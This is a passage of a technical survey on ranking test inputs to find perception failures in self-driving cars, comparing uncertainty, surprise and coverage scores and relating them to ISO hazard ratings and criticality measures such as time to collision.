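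Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* with six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is high if the predicted class and its probability hardly change. Across 16 combinations of dataset and network, the consistency score separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 81.9, compared with 87.6 for the top probability and 87.4 for the gap between the top two scores.

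They also explain why the extra runs added so little. For the class to flip, the runner-up has to make up the whole gap. If the scores are 5 and 3, the cheapest way is for the first to fall by 1 and the second to rise by 1, a total movement of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. In general,

gap ≤ √2 × movement of the scores

whenever the class flips. The gap is already known from the original image, so the changes can add information only if wrong predictions move more than right ones with the same gap. On clean images they hardly did. The amount of movement separated the two with an AUROC of 51.5, barely better than guessing.

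One network, for example, made stable mistakes on a set of retinal scans. It classified only 63% of the scans correctly, but on average 91% of its predictions stayed the same after a change. It recognised 12% of the scans that showed drusen (deposits beneath the retina), which appeared in 8% of the training images, and its wrong answers on these scans were as stable as its other predictions.

Consistency did help when something had inflated the model's confidence. On images with added noise, it beat the gap by 5 to 11 points, probably because blurring removed some of the noise. When the attacker made very small changes and did not know about the check, consistency also separated clean images from adversarial ones with an AUROC of 83, compared with 37 for the top probability.

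### Close to the boundary but unimportant

Many cases near the boundary don't matter to safety. If the detector can barely tell whether a vehicle is a bus or a lorry, the case is very close to a boundary, but the car should keep clear of the vehicle either way. A team can reduce this problem by measuring the distance only to classes that would change what the car does. In the earlier example, the person was at a distance of 2 from "cyclist" and 1 from "post". If the car brakes for people and cyclists alike, only the distance to "post" is relevant.

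Other cases near the boundary are ambiguous, like the dim shape at dusk. Some of the digits with the highest scores in the tests by Ouyang and colleagues are so badly written that people can't read them either. We learn little about the network when it fails on such a digit, but a car still needs to respond safely to a shape that nobody could identify.

### Changes that the world produces

The nearest boundary point may be an image that no camera would record, because reaching it requires a precise adjustment to thousands of pixels. Common changes to an image, however, can be large when measured pixel by pixel. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows a photograph of a car that a network labels "dog" after a rotation of at most 30 degrees and a shift of at most three pixels. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) notes that similarity is very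 hard to define formally, and gives the example of whether an image and a cropped version of it should count as similar.

Pixel distance is also a poor guide to which ordinary changes cause trouble. When Kalita and Singh applied their changes to CIFAR-10, they got these results:

| Change | Average pixel distance | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More brightness | 19.1 | 2.8% |
| Rotation by two degrees | 15.2 | 9.8% |
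| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% |
| Faint noise | 2.6 | 6.1% |

Brightening moved the images twice as far as compression did but flipped about an eighth as many predictions. For a safety test, it is better to measure distance along changes the car will meet, for example by finding the thinnest fog in which the detector misses a pedestrian.

Kalita and Singh also offer a guarantee for a chosen set of changes that takes little computation. They applied their six changes to 1,000 unlabelled images, recorded the largest movement of the scores for each image, and multiplied it by √2. They set a threshold that about 95% of the results fell below. A new image passes if its gap is above the threshold, and it can then flip only if its scores move unusually far. In 84 runs, an average of 23% of images passed, and at most 0.3% in any run both passed and flipped. The network was right on 98.9% of the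 images that passed and 82.6% of the rest.

A team could assign lower priority to images that pass, but only if they resemble the 1,000 images used to set the threshold. The guarantee covers only flips in the model's prediction, so an image with a stable but wrong prediction can also pass.

### Tasks without a single boundary

All these methods assume that the model assigns one class to the whole input. An object detector also decides whether to report an object and where to draw its box, and each decision has its own boundary. A small change to the input might leave the class "person" unchanged but move the person's box from the lane to the pavement. For a self-driving car, that shift matters more than a change from "person" to "cyclist".

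A model that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, has no classes and therefore no boundary between them. For this reason, Kim and colleagues applied DSA only to classifiers. Byun and colleagues likewise left it out when they tested a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. They counted an output as wrong if its error exceeded a fixed limit. Such a limit creates a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, but a team must already know the right answer to locate that boundary.

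## Experiments on which scores find failures first

To compare scores, researchers take a set of labelled test inputs and hide the labels. They run the model on every input, rank the inputs by a score, reveal the labels in that order, and note where the model's errors appear. If most of the errors are near the front, a team that has to stop labelling early will have found most of them. Labelling is usually the most expensive part of testing. Feng and colleagues, who proposed the Gini score, point out that more than 49,000 people took about nine years to label the photographs in ImageNet.

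### How to grade a ranking

Most of these studies report the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a measure from conventional software testing. If the model fails on M of N inputs, and the failures have ranks r₁ to r_M, then

APFD = 1 − (r₁ + … + r_M) / (N × M) + 1/(2N)

Suppose a model fails on 2 of 10 inputs. If a ranking puts the failures first and third, its APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they come fifth and eighth, the APFD is 1 − 13/20 + 1/20 = 0.40, which is worse than the average of 0.5 for random orders.

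The highest possible APFD is 1 − M/(2N). That is 0.9 in this example, but only 0.75 for a model that fails on half the inputs, so APFDs from test sets with different error rates aren't directly comparable. A simple formula connects APFD with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random error ranks ahead of a random correct prediction:

APFD = 0.5 + accuracy × (AUROC − 0.5)

In the first ranking above, the error comes first in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. With an accuracy of 0.8, that gives the same APFD of 0.85.

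A ranking can have a good APFD and still put a group of failures last. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 inputs, and a ranking puts 45 of the failures first and the other five at the end. Its APFD is still 0.88. If the team ranked by uncertainty, those five are mistakes the model made with high confidence, like the woman printed on the van.

### The 2022 replication

Feng and colleagues had found that the Gini score beat surprise adequacy and neuron coverage. Neuron coverage adapts an idea from software testing, where testers prefer tests that run code no earlier test has run. One version counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold.

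Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with 39 scores. Besides Gini, they tested four other uncertainty scores, 10 based on surprise and 24 based on neuron coverage. They trained 100 networks on each of four datasets. Every network ranked two test sets, one clean and one that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. These are some of the average APFDs, with the clean set first:

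| Score | Digits | Clothing | Objects | Film reviews | Time to rank the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.982 / 0.881 | 0.864 / 0.723 | 0.708 / 0.688 | 0.735 / 0.689 | 1 s |
| Gini | 0.982 / 0.878 | 0.864 / 0.724 | 0.709 / 0.689 | 0.735 / 0.689 | 1 s |
| Dropout, 200 runs | 0.974 / 0.906 | 0.837 / 0.731 | – | 0.604 / 0.566 | 221 s |
| Distance-based surprise (DSA) | 0.925 / 0.697 | 0.767 / 0.715 | 0.612 / 0.579 | 0.662 / 0.652 | 1,060 s |
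| Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) | 0.875 / 0.651 | 0.610 / 0.643 | 0.498 / 0.473 | 0.558 / 0.561 | 152 s |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.386 / 0.450 | 0.413 / 0.454 | 0.486 / 0.465 | 0.265 / 0.308 | 11 s |

The replication confirmed that Gini beats surprise and neuron coverage, but it also showed that Gini is no better than the top probability, the simplest score of all. Weiss and Tonella measured effect sizes by how consistently one score beat another across the 100 networks. The advantage of Gini, entropy and the top probability over surprise and neuron coverage had a very large effect size, while the differences among the three were negligible. (On the film reviews, which have only two classes, they had to tie.)

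Dropout did best on the corrupted digits and clothing, but it needed 200 runs and did much worse than the top probability on the reviews.

Most of the neuron coverage scores did little better than random order, and some did much worse. Reversing a ranking changes its APFD from x to 1 − x, so reversing the activation coverage ranking for clean film reviews would give 0.735, as good as ranking by the top probability. On the clean images, reversal would give only 0.51 to 0.61. A team without labels wouldn't know whether to reverse the ranking.

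The earlier *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) also favours uncertainty. It reports that its uncertainty scores beat surprise adequacy and had a correlation of about 0.4 with misclassification on real data. That correlation makes them useful for choosing what to label first, but many errors still have low uncertainty scores.

Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs because they thought the adversarial inputs in the original study gave Gini an unfair advantage. An attack that makes the smallest change needed to flip the class leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where the top two probabilities are nearly equal. Gini's APFD on the digits was above 0.98 with the original study's adversarial images, but 0.878 with corrupted ones.

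### Ambiguity and atypicality together

The method from Li and colleagues that combines ambiguity with atypicality is called DuFP, and it has some of the best published results. It estimates how densely the training examples of each class surround a new input:

1. Record the features of every training example from the layer before the output, and scale each list of features to length one.
2. For the new input z and each class c, measure the distance r_c(z) to the k-th nearest training example of that class. The number k is the same small share η of every class, so that large and small classes are comparable.
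3. Compute the density f(z | c) = η / (V × r_c(z)ᵈ), where d is the number of features and V is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions.

For the clothing images, which have 6,000 training examples per class, η works out at about seven neighbours.

The two scores follow from these densities. The probability of each class is proportional to its density times its share of the training data, and

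ambiguity = probability of the strongest rival class / probability of the predicted class

atypicality = 1 / density of the predicted class

With 64 features, doubling a distance divides the density by 2⁶⁴. DuFP therefore takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them:

final score = (1 − λ) × ambiguity + λ × atypicality

Li and colleagues chose λ = 0.2 for most datasets using held-out training data. Suppose one input has an ambiguity of 0.6 and an atypicality of 0.1, and another has an ambiguity of 0.5 and an atypicality of 0.9. Their final scores are 0.50 and 0.58, so the less ambiguous input ranks higher because few training examples support its prediction.

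The 18 tests in which DuFP came first 14 times and second four times used four image datasets and two text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Only 22 of the 23 other methods could rank a whole test set, and some did not run on every network. A different method won each of the four tests that DuFP lost, including neuron coverage on adversarial images of house numbers. These are averages over the six datasets:

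| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 0.877 | 0.769 | 0.724 |
| Top probability | 0.854 | 0.754 | 0.657 |
| NNS, which also uses the probabilities of similar inputs | 0.844 | 0.751 | 0.681 |
| Surprise coverage, best version | 0.543 | 0.530 | 0.523 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.489 | 0.513 | 0.538 |

DuFP improved on the top probability by 0.023 on clean data and 0.015 on corrupted data. Its advantage was larger on adversarial data, but almost all of that advantage came from three sets of small images on which the top probability did no better than random order. Few corner cases on the road are adversarial, so the gains on clean and corrupted data are a better guide to what a car maker could expect. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per dataset, while the top probability took less than a tenth of a second. Much of DuFP's time goes to extracting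 training features, which a team can reuse.

The adversarial results seem to contradict Weiss and Tonella, who expected scores based on probabilities to catch adversarial images easily. The choice of attacks probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues mixed five attacks on images, and some of them keep changing an image after the network already misclassifies it, which can make the network confident in the wrong class.

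To find out what each half of DuFP contributes, Li and colleagues varied λ from 0 (ambiguity only) to 1 (atypicality only). APFD typically rose and then fell as λ increased. They illustrated the reason with two crescent-shaped classes of points on a plane. Ambiguity alone gives low scores to points far outside both crescents, where the model can be confidently wrong, while atypicality alone underrates errors near the decision boundary. Ambiguity provides most of the information, and atypicality corrects some of what it misses.

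On the dataset with 100 classes, the best λ was only 0.01. Li and colleagues think this is because each class had few examples for estimating its density. Atypicality may therefore contribute little for a detector with many rare classes, where a team would most want it.

They also replaced the nearest-neighbour density with four other estimates, including Gaussian mixtures, and all of them did worse.

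### Where the comparisons disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, reached a very different conclusion about surprise. They compared 15 methods on digits, film reviews, possibly malicious Android apps, and steering angles for a car. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs, an average of 125, and they counted the model's errors on those inputs. Across 22 classification settings, the surprise score DSA found 105 errors on average, compared with 59 for Gini and 16 for random selection.

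| Study | What it measured | Probability-based score | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and Tonella | Average APFD, eight test sets | 0.784 (top probability) | 0.701 |
| Liu and colleagues | Area compared with a perfect ranking, 14 networks | 0.883 (top probability) | 0.878 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Errors among an average of 125 inputs, 22 settings | 59 (Gini) | 105 |

One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues looked only at the front of the ranking, while APFD covers all of it. But Liu and colleagues also measured the first 500 inputs, where DSA did worse than the top probability on 13 of the 14 networks.

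The DSA results are also surprisingly good. On a test set that included Android apps from 2019, the classifier was 96% accurate, yet every input DSA chose was an error, at all four budgets. Someone should repeat this with independent code before a team relies on it. The replication should check that DSA compares each input with the class the model predicted, because comparing it with the correct class would reveal which predictions were wrong.

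The low figures for surprise in the DuFP study are inconclusive because Li and colleagues tested surprise only in the form of coverage. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise into intervals and prefers inputs that fall in an interval not yet covered, so it deliberately selects some unsurprising inputs. Weiss and Tonella found that ranking inputs by surprise itself often worked better.

Studies also disagree about dropout. It did best on the corrupted digits in 2022, but Liu and colleagues found it worse than random order on several networks. On one CIFAR-100 network, it scored 0.487 on their measure, compared with 0.560 for random order.

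Some methods learn from errors that people have already labelled. One of these, TDPR, trains a separate model to recognise errors from how the network's predictions changed during training. On adversarial images, it had the highest average, 0.946, compared with 0.937 for Liu and colleagues' own checkpoint method and 0.895 for the top probability. In *TestRank*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) instead check whether the network was right on similar labelled inputs. They designed this to catch errors far from the decision boundary, after finding that most of a network's errors on CIFAR-10 had high confidence. If a team has already labelled several printed vans that fooled its detector, such a method could move the next one up the list, even though the detector's confidence is high.

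### Beyond classification

For steering angles, to which DSA and class probabilities don't apply, Zhang and colleagues found that neuron coverage did best in six of eight settings. It found 66 errors on average, compared with 38 for random selection. On one of the four networks, though, it found fewer errors than random selection.

They counted steering errors in an unusual way. They set 11 limits, from 0 to 25 degrees, counted the predictions that missed the correct angle by more than each limit, and averaged the 11 counts. A prediction off by 6 degrees exceeds three of the limits and counts as 3/11 of an error, while one off by 30 degrees counts as a whole error. Larger errors therefore count more, but even a small one can be dangerous on a narrow bridge.

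For object detection, *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) reports that the number of errors did not match their effect on average precision. The study therefore gives each type of error a weight:

weight = gain in average precision from correcting all errors of that type / number of those errors

For example, if correcting 200 badly placed boxes would raise average precision by 0.04, each error has a weight of 0.0002. If correcting 50 wrong classes would raise it by 0.03, each has a weight of 0.0006. An image's priority then depends on both the number of its errors and their expected effect on average precision.

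This is a kind of relevance weight, but it measures relevance to a benchmark, not to safety. The method also gives no priority to images in which the detector finds nothing, including those in which it has missed the only pedestrian, so the team can reach these images only through random sampling.

Liu and colleagues also tried their checkpoint method on two small language models, counting an output as a failure if it shared too little wording with a reference text. The method was the best for one model and slightly behind the best for the other. A correct answer in different words would count as a failure under this definition, so the experiment is a weak test for safety.

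### What counting errors leaves out

APFD does not account for how severe each failure is. Suppose a model fails on 2 of 10 inputs, and a ranking puts those two first and eighth, which gives an APFD of 0.60. If the first failure would kill a pedestrian and the other would cause a slightly late lane change, a team with time for five tests finds the fatal one. If the two failures swap places, the APFD is still 0.60, but the team finds only the late lane change.

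A weighted version of APFD could distinguish these rankings. If the fatal failure counts ten times as much, the weighted average rank is (10 × 1 + 1 × 8)/11 = 1.6 in the first case and (10 × 8 + 1 × 1)/11 = 7.4 in the second. The formula then gives 0.89 and 0.31. All the comparisons of classifiers above use unweighted counts, so they don't show which score finds the most harmful failures first, or which errors would affect the whole system. Weiss and Tonella note that the rest of a system can sometimes compensate for a wrong prediction, as when a car's lidar corrects its camera.

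Many errors may also have the same cause. APFD counts twenty printed vans as twenty faults, although one repair might fix them all. Zhang and colleagues tried to count causes by grouping errors with similar features and treating each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained models on 85% of the errors in one group. For the steering networks, accuracy rose by an average of 87 points on the rest of that group, but by only 19 points on other groups.

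Counting groups of errors instead of individual errors can reverse a comparison between methods. For one network that classified film reviews, DSA found an average of 123 errors from only two groups. A method that combines uncertain familiar inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found about 35 errors from seven or eight groups. The second set of errors would probably be more useful to an engineer repairing the network.

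Liu and colleagues counted kinds of confusion instead, such as a cat labelled as a dog. Among 500 images from CIFAR-100, their checkpoint method revealed 374 kinds and Gini revealed 360. Kinds of confusion are easier to count, but one kind can have several causes. A detector might mistake pedestrians for posts because of darkness in one image and an umbrella in another.

A score can also do well on the corrupted test sets just by separating corrupted inputs from clean ones, because Weiss and Tonella mixed the two, as did Zhang and colleagues. Suppose 500 clean images contain 5 errors and 500 corrupted images contain 200. A score that puts all the corrupted images first but orders each half randomly has an APFD of 0.74. Ranking the corrupted images separately fixes this problem, which also affected the density results on fog.

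Common corruptions such as noise and blur also affect the whole image and don't change the objects in it. They may be a reasonable substitute for bad weather or a dirty lens, but they don't test whether a score would find a printed van, a new kind of scooter or a child half hidden by a parked car.

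## How much harm a failure could do, from hazard analysis and simulation

Severity depends on what the vehicle does after the model's error and on who is nearby. Engineers estimate it by rating hazards, or by using simulations and traffic recordings to measure how close an encounter comes to a collision.

### How engineers rate a hazard

ISO 26262, the vehicle standard for malfunctions, requires a hazard analysis early in development. Engineers list the ways a system could misbehave, such as braking for no reason, and combine each with a driving situation, such as a motorway with a vehicle close behind. They call the combination a hazardous event and give it three ratings, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes:

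- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently), and describes how often the car is in the driving situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and describes how well an average driver could avoid the harm. C3 is the worst rating.

A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and D brings the strictest development requirements. Events with low ratings get "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary development processes are enough. This is the part of the table for C3:

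| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | A | B | C | D |

Each step down in controllability lowers the level by one, so a level D event would be level C if its controllability were C2. For self-driving cars, controllability is generally rated C3, because the person inside may be unable to take over. The level then depends only on severity and exposure.

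According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), engineers can look up severity ratings in tables of speeds and collision types, and exposure ratings in a catalogue of driving situations from the German car industry association. To rate controllability, they often rely on the judgement of experienced testers, supported by statistics.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure is ambiguous, because engineers can base it on how often a situation occurs or on what share of driving time it takes up. Suppose a lorry follows the car closely for a few seconds on almost every trip. That is E4 by frequency but E2 by duration, since it takes up less than 1% of driving time. For an event rated S3 and C3, using duration instead of frequency lowers the level from D to B.

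### When the system works as designed

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise from insufficient specifications or performance rather than from malfunctions. For example, a specification might set a detection range too short for the roads where the car drives, or a detector might miss too many obstacles. The standard also applies when a working detector mistakes a photograph for a person.

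An insufficiency causes harm only in certain circumstances. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the standard's chain of events. A triggering condition, such as an obstacle with an unusual appearance in bad weather, makes the detector miss the obstacle. The car then fails to brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. If the obstacle is in the car's lane, this becomes a hazardous event, and people get hurt unless someone reacts in time.

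ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that verification focuses on known unsafe scenarios, while validation searches for unknown unsafe ones. For example, a printed van is an unknown unsafe scenario until someone discovers that the detector fails on it. It becomes a known safe scenario once the team has fixed the failure and tested the fix.

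Under ISO 21448, engineers still rate severity, exposure and controllability, but they don't convert the ratings into an ASIL. If an event is rated above S0 and C0, they have to analyse its causes, estimate how likely it is and compare the risk with acceptance criteria.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, worked through an example with the emergency brake of a driverless robot vehicle. The vehicle uses lidar and drives towards a stationary object at 50 km/h. The distance it needs to stop is

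d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

where v is the speed (13.9 m/s), ρ the response time (1 s), a the acceleration it may still be applying during that time (2 m/s²) and b the braking deceleration (5 m/s²). The result is about 40 metres. These are three of the triggering conditions in their analysis:

| Triggering condition | Effect on the system | Hazard | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | The lidar's range may become shorter than the distance to the object | Collision with the object | S2, E1 |
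| Heavy fog | Fog particles may look like objects | Braking for nothing | S1, E2 |
| Heavy rain | The wet road lengthens the stopping distance | Collision with the object | S2, E1 |

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues assumed C3 throughout because there was no operator to step in. All three rows would come out as QM in the ISO 26262 table, although the comparison is loose because their severity scale runs from no effect to a high effect and doesn't mention injuries. The team still has to deal with all three under ISO 21448, and Expósito Jiménez and colleagues suggest adding radar for snow and adapting the braking distance to rain.

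Neither standard was written specifically for machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds guidance on the risk from inadequate outputs of AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with the other two standards and give the AI system its own safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers derive these requirements from sources such as the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the input space and weaknesses that appear during operation.

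However, ISO/PAS 8800 does not offer a new way to measure harm. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. Nobody has yet provided that conversion for cars that drive themselves under set conditions.

All three standards are due for revision, but these editions were still current in December 2026:

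| Standard | Current edition | State of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | ISO has marked Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, for revision. A draft of Part 8 went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | ISO began studying a working draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |

### From the printed woman to a rating

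Suppose the van with the printed woman is ahead of the automated car on an expressway, and another car follows 20 metres behind. All three vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h.

1. The detector reports a person in the lane for 2.5 seconds.
2. The car brakes at 6 m/s² for as long as the detector reports her.
3. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, and then brakes just as hard for just as long.
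4. The gap shrinks by 6 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres if nothing stops it. Since the gap was only 20 metres, the cars collide, with a speed difference of about 20 km/h.

The rating depends on the situation. An engineer might give these ratings to the same mistake:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street at 30 km/h, nobody behind | S0 | – | – | None |
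| Expressway, car 20 metres behind | S1 | E4 | C3 | B |
| Expressway, heavy lorry 20 metres behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |

How long the error lasts also matters. If the detector reports the woman in a single 0.1-second frame, the gap shrinks by only 0.9 metres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define hazardous errors as patterns over time. They work backwards from the hazardous behaviour to the patterns of error that could cause it, then limit how often each pattern may occur. In this example, the braking becomes dangerous when it lasts longer than 20 / (6 × 1.5) = 2.2 seconds.

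The same reasoning applies to missed objects. If the robot vehicle needs 40 metres to stop and its lidar can detect the object from 60 metres, it can miss the object for about 1.4 seconds and still stop in time. If each frame lasts 0.1 seconds, 20 misses in a row could lead to a collision, while 20 scattered over the approach might do no harm. A test that only counts frames with errors gives both cases the same score.

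Czarnecki and Kuwajima also separate the conditions that affect the sensor from those that affect the harm. The picture on the van changes what the camera records, but not how badly a rear-end collision hurts people. The car behind affects how badly people are hurt, but the front camera can't see it. This separation lets engineers rate a hazard before they know everything that could trigger it.

The ratings are also of limited use for ranking corner cases, because different causes of the same hazardous event get the same rating. A shadow or a cloud of steam that causes the same braking as the printed woman is rated the same as she is. The exposure class measures how often another vehicle follows closely, not how often printed vans appear. A team can use the ratings to sort its corner cases into a few groups, but it needs other measures to order the cases within each group.

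### How far experts agree

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) warned in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* that hazard analysis ratings may not match the real risk (a validity problem) and that different experts may rate the same event differently (a reliability problem).

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazardous events from industrial projects. Two safety engineers reviewed each event independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries. A senior engineer settled the rest.

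This agreement is encouraging, but two engineers who start from scratch would probably agree less often. These two had trained together on the definitions and on difficult examples, and they were reviewing ratings from earlier workshops. The 90% includes agreement on written descriptions of the hazards, and every event involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force. Some agreement also comes from chance. If two engineers both rate 80% of events "A" and the rest "B", each choosing the events at random, they will agree on 68% of events on average.

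Experts in a field without such detailed definitions agreed much less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a language model's answers about mental health. For the severity of potential harm, only about 19% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most on the answers with the highest stakes, and their disagreements were systematic because they followed different clinical principles. Defined injury classes probably help car engineers agree.

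Wu and colleagues also tested whether nine language models, including GPT-5.5, could rate hazards. The models wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but rated them badly. The best score for the integrity level was a macro-F1 of 0.261, where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. Controllability was the hardest rating to predict, with a best score of 0.216.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made some of the most dangerous mistakes more common. Of the events that should have had level A, B or C, the models rated 14.9% as QM without written reasoning and 41.0% with it. Newer models may do better, but on this evidence a team could use a language model to suggest hazards and should leave the ratings to engineers.

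### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

A criticality measure avoids expert ratings by calculating how close an encounter came to a collision. The best known is time to collision (TTC), which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds:

TTC = distance / (speed of the following vehicle − speed of the vehicle ahead)

If a car travels at 20 m/s and a lorry 30 metres ahead travels at 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 30 / (20 − 10) = 3 seconds. The measure fails when the speeds are equal. A car five metres behind the lorry at the same speed has an infinite TTC, although it would hit the lorry if the lorry braked hard.

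Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a piece of road and another entering it:

PET = time the second road user enters − time the first one leaves

If a cyclist leaves the shared part of a junction at 4.0 seconds and a car enters it at 5.2 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET also detects the car that follows the lorry too closely, because at 20 m/s the car reaches the place the lorry has just left after 5/20 = 0.25 seconds. But PET does not detect a car that stops just short of the cyclist, because that car never enters the shared space.

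Time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) measure closeness in time but leave out how severe a collision would be. A TTC of one second could mean that two cars are 5 metres apart and closing at 18 km/h, or 30 metres apart and closing at 108 km/h. The kinetic energy due to the closing speed is 36 times higher in the second case. A team that ranks scenarios by TTC or PET should therefore also record the speed at which a collision would happen.

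### The same gap in different traffic

A PET of one second is common in dense traffic but unusual on an empty motorway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *How corner is a corner case?*, using highD, a dataset of vehicle movements on motorways. The smallest PET between one car and the vehicles around it over about seven seconds was one second or less in 31.9% of clips with three to five vehicles, and in 60.9% of clips with nine or more.

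They therefore score a scenario by its percentile among the futures that could naturally follow the same traffic history. A scenario at percentile 0.9 is more critical than 90% of those futures. If F(y) is the share of natural futures with a PET of y or less, the PET that corresponds to percentile p is

q(p) = the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ 1 − p

Suppose that after one history, 10% of natural futures have a PET of 0.6 seconds or less. A request for percentile 0.9 then means a PET of 0.6 seconds. After a history with denser traffic, the same request might mean 0.3 seconds.

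Generating a scenario takes four steps:

1. A network reads just under a second of traffic and predicts how likely each PET is over the next seven seconds. Each history has only one recorded future, so the network learns from 9,913 clips what tends to follow different kinds of traffic.
2. The program uses this distribution to convert the requested percentile into a target PET.
3. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into vehicle movements in 50 steps, generates a path for every vehicle. During the last 15 steps, the program measures the PET and adjusts the paths towards the target.
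4. The program measures the PET of the finished scenario and converts it back into a percentile.

Liu and colleagues tested five percentiles on 96 histories, with three random starts each. Of the 1,440 requests, 1,422 produced a scenario within 0.05 of the requested percentile. Without the adjustments in the third step, only 24.8% did. For TTC in car-following scenarios, the full method met the same margin on 98.6% of requests.

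These figures measure how well the program hits its target, not whether the percentiles are right. Liu and colleagues used the same predicted distribution to set the target and to score the result, so they checked the distribution separately against 11,649 recorded clips. Its average error score was 0.106 seconds, compared with 0.338 seconds for the best of the simpler statistical methods they tried.

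They then replaced the main car with a simple rule-based planner to see whether higher percentiles made driving harder. Hard braking here means a deceleration of more than 4 m/s²:

| Scenarios | Planner braked hard | Another vehicle hit it from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 3.12% | 1.04% |
| Percentile 0.1 | 3.82% | 0.00% |
| Percentile 0.5 | 3.82% | 1.04% |
| Percentile 0.7 | 4.51% | 1.39% |
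| Percentile 0.9 | 12.85% | 14.58% |

At percentile 0.9, the planner braked hard 4.1 times as often as in recorded traffic, but the difficulty hardly changed at lower percentiles. The collision figures are too high to take literally because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and couldn't brake for the planner.

The percentile helps a team find scenarios that are equally unusual in different traffic, but it is less suitable for ranking harm. A driver has no more time to react to a one-second gap in dense traffic, where such gaps are common, than in light traffic. Liu and colleagues suggest storing the PET alongside the percentile, and the PET seems more relevant to a significance score.

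### Which errors matter to the car

TTC and PET describe the encounter, while other measures start from the perception error and estimate whether it could change the outcome. The simplest of these use distance. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes one for pedestrians, the greatest distance up to which the detector detects every pedestrian. If that distance is 35 metres, the detector isn't good enough for a speed at which the car needs 40 metres to stop.

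A reachability measure shows whether a pedestrian could enter the car's path before the car has passed, which distance alone does not. Suppose a pedestrian stands 5 metres from the lane and 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The car will draw level with her in 2 seconds. If she walks at 1.5 m/s, she covers 3 metres in that time and stays clear, but if she runs at 3 m/s, she covers 6 metres and could be hit. Her relevance therefore depends on the speed the engineers assume, and a cautious team would assume that she might run.

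The Object Criticality Model gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for its distance, for whether its path crosses the car's, and for its time to collision, then combines the three scores into one weight. A detector's safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the objects it detects divided by the total weight of all the objects. If three cars have weights of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1 and the detector misses only the first, its ordinary recall is 2/3 = 0.67, but its weighted recall is 0.3/1.3 = 0.23.

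Planner-centred metrics run the planning software twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two plans. Planning KL-divergence (PKL) does this with the probabilities that the planner gives to the car's future positions. For one moment in time, it is

Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)), summed over the positions x

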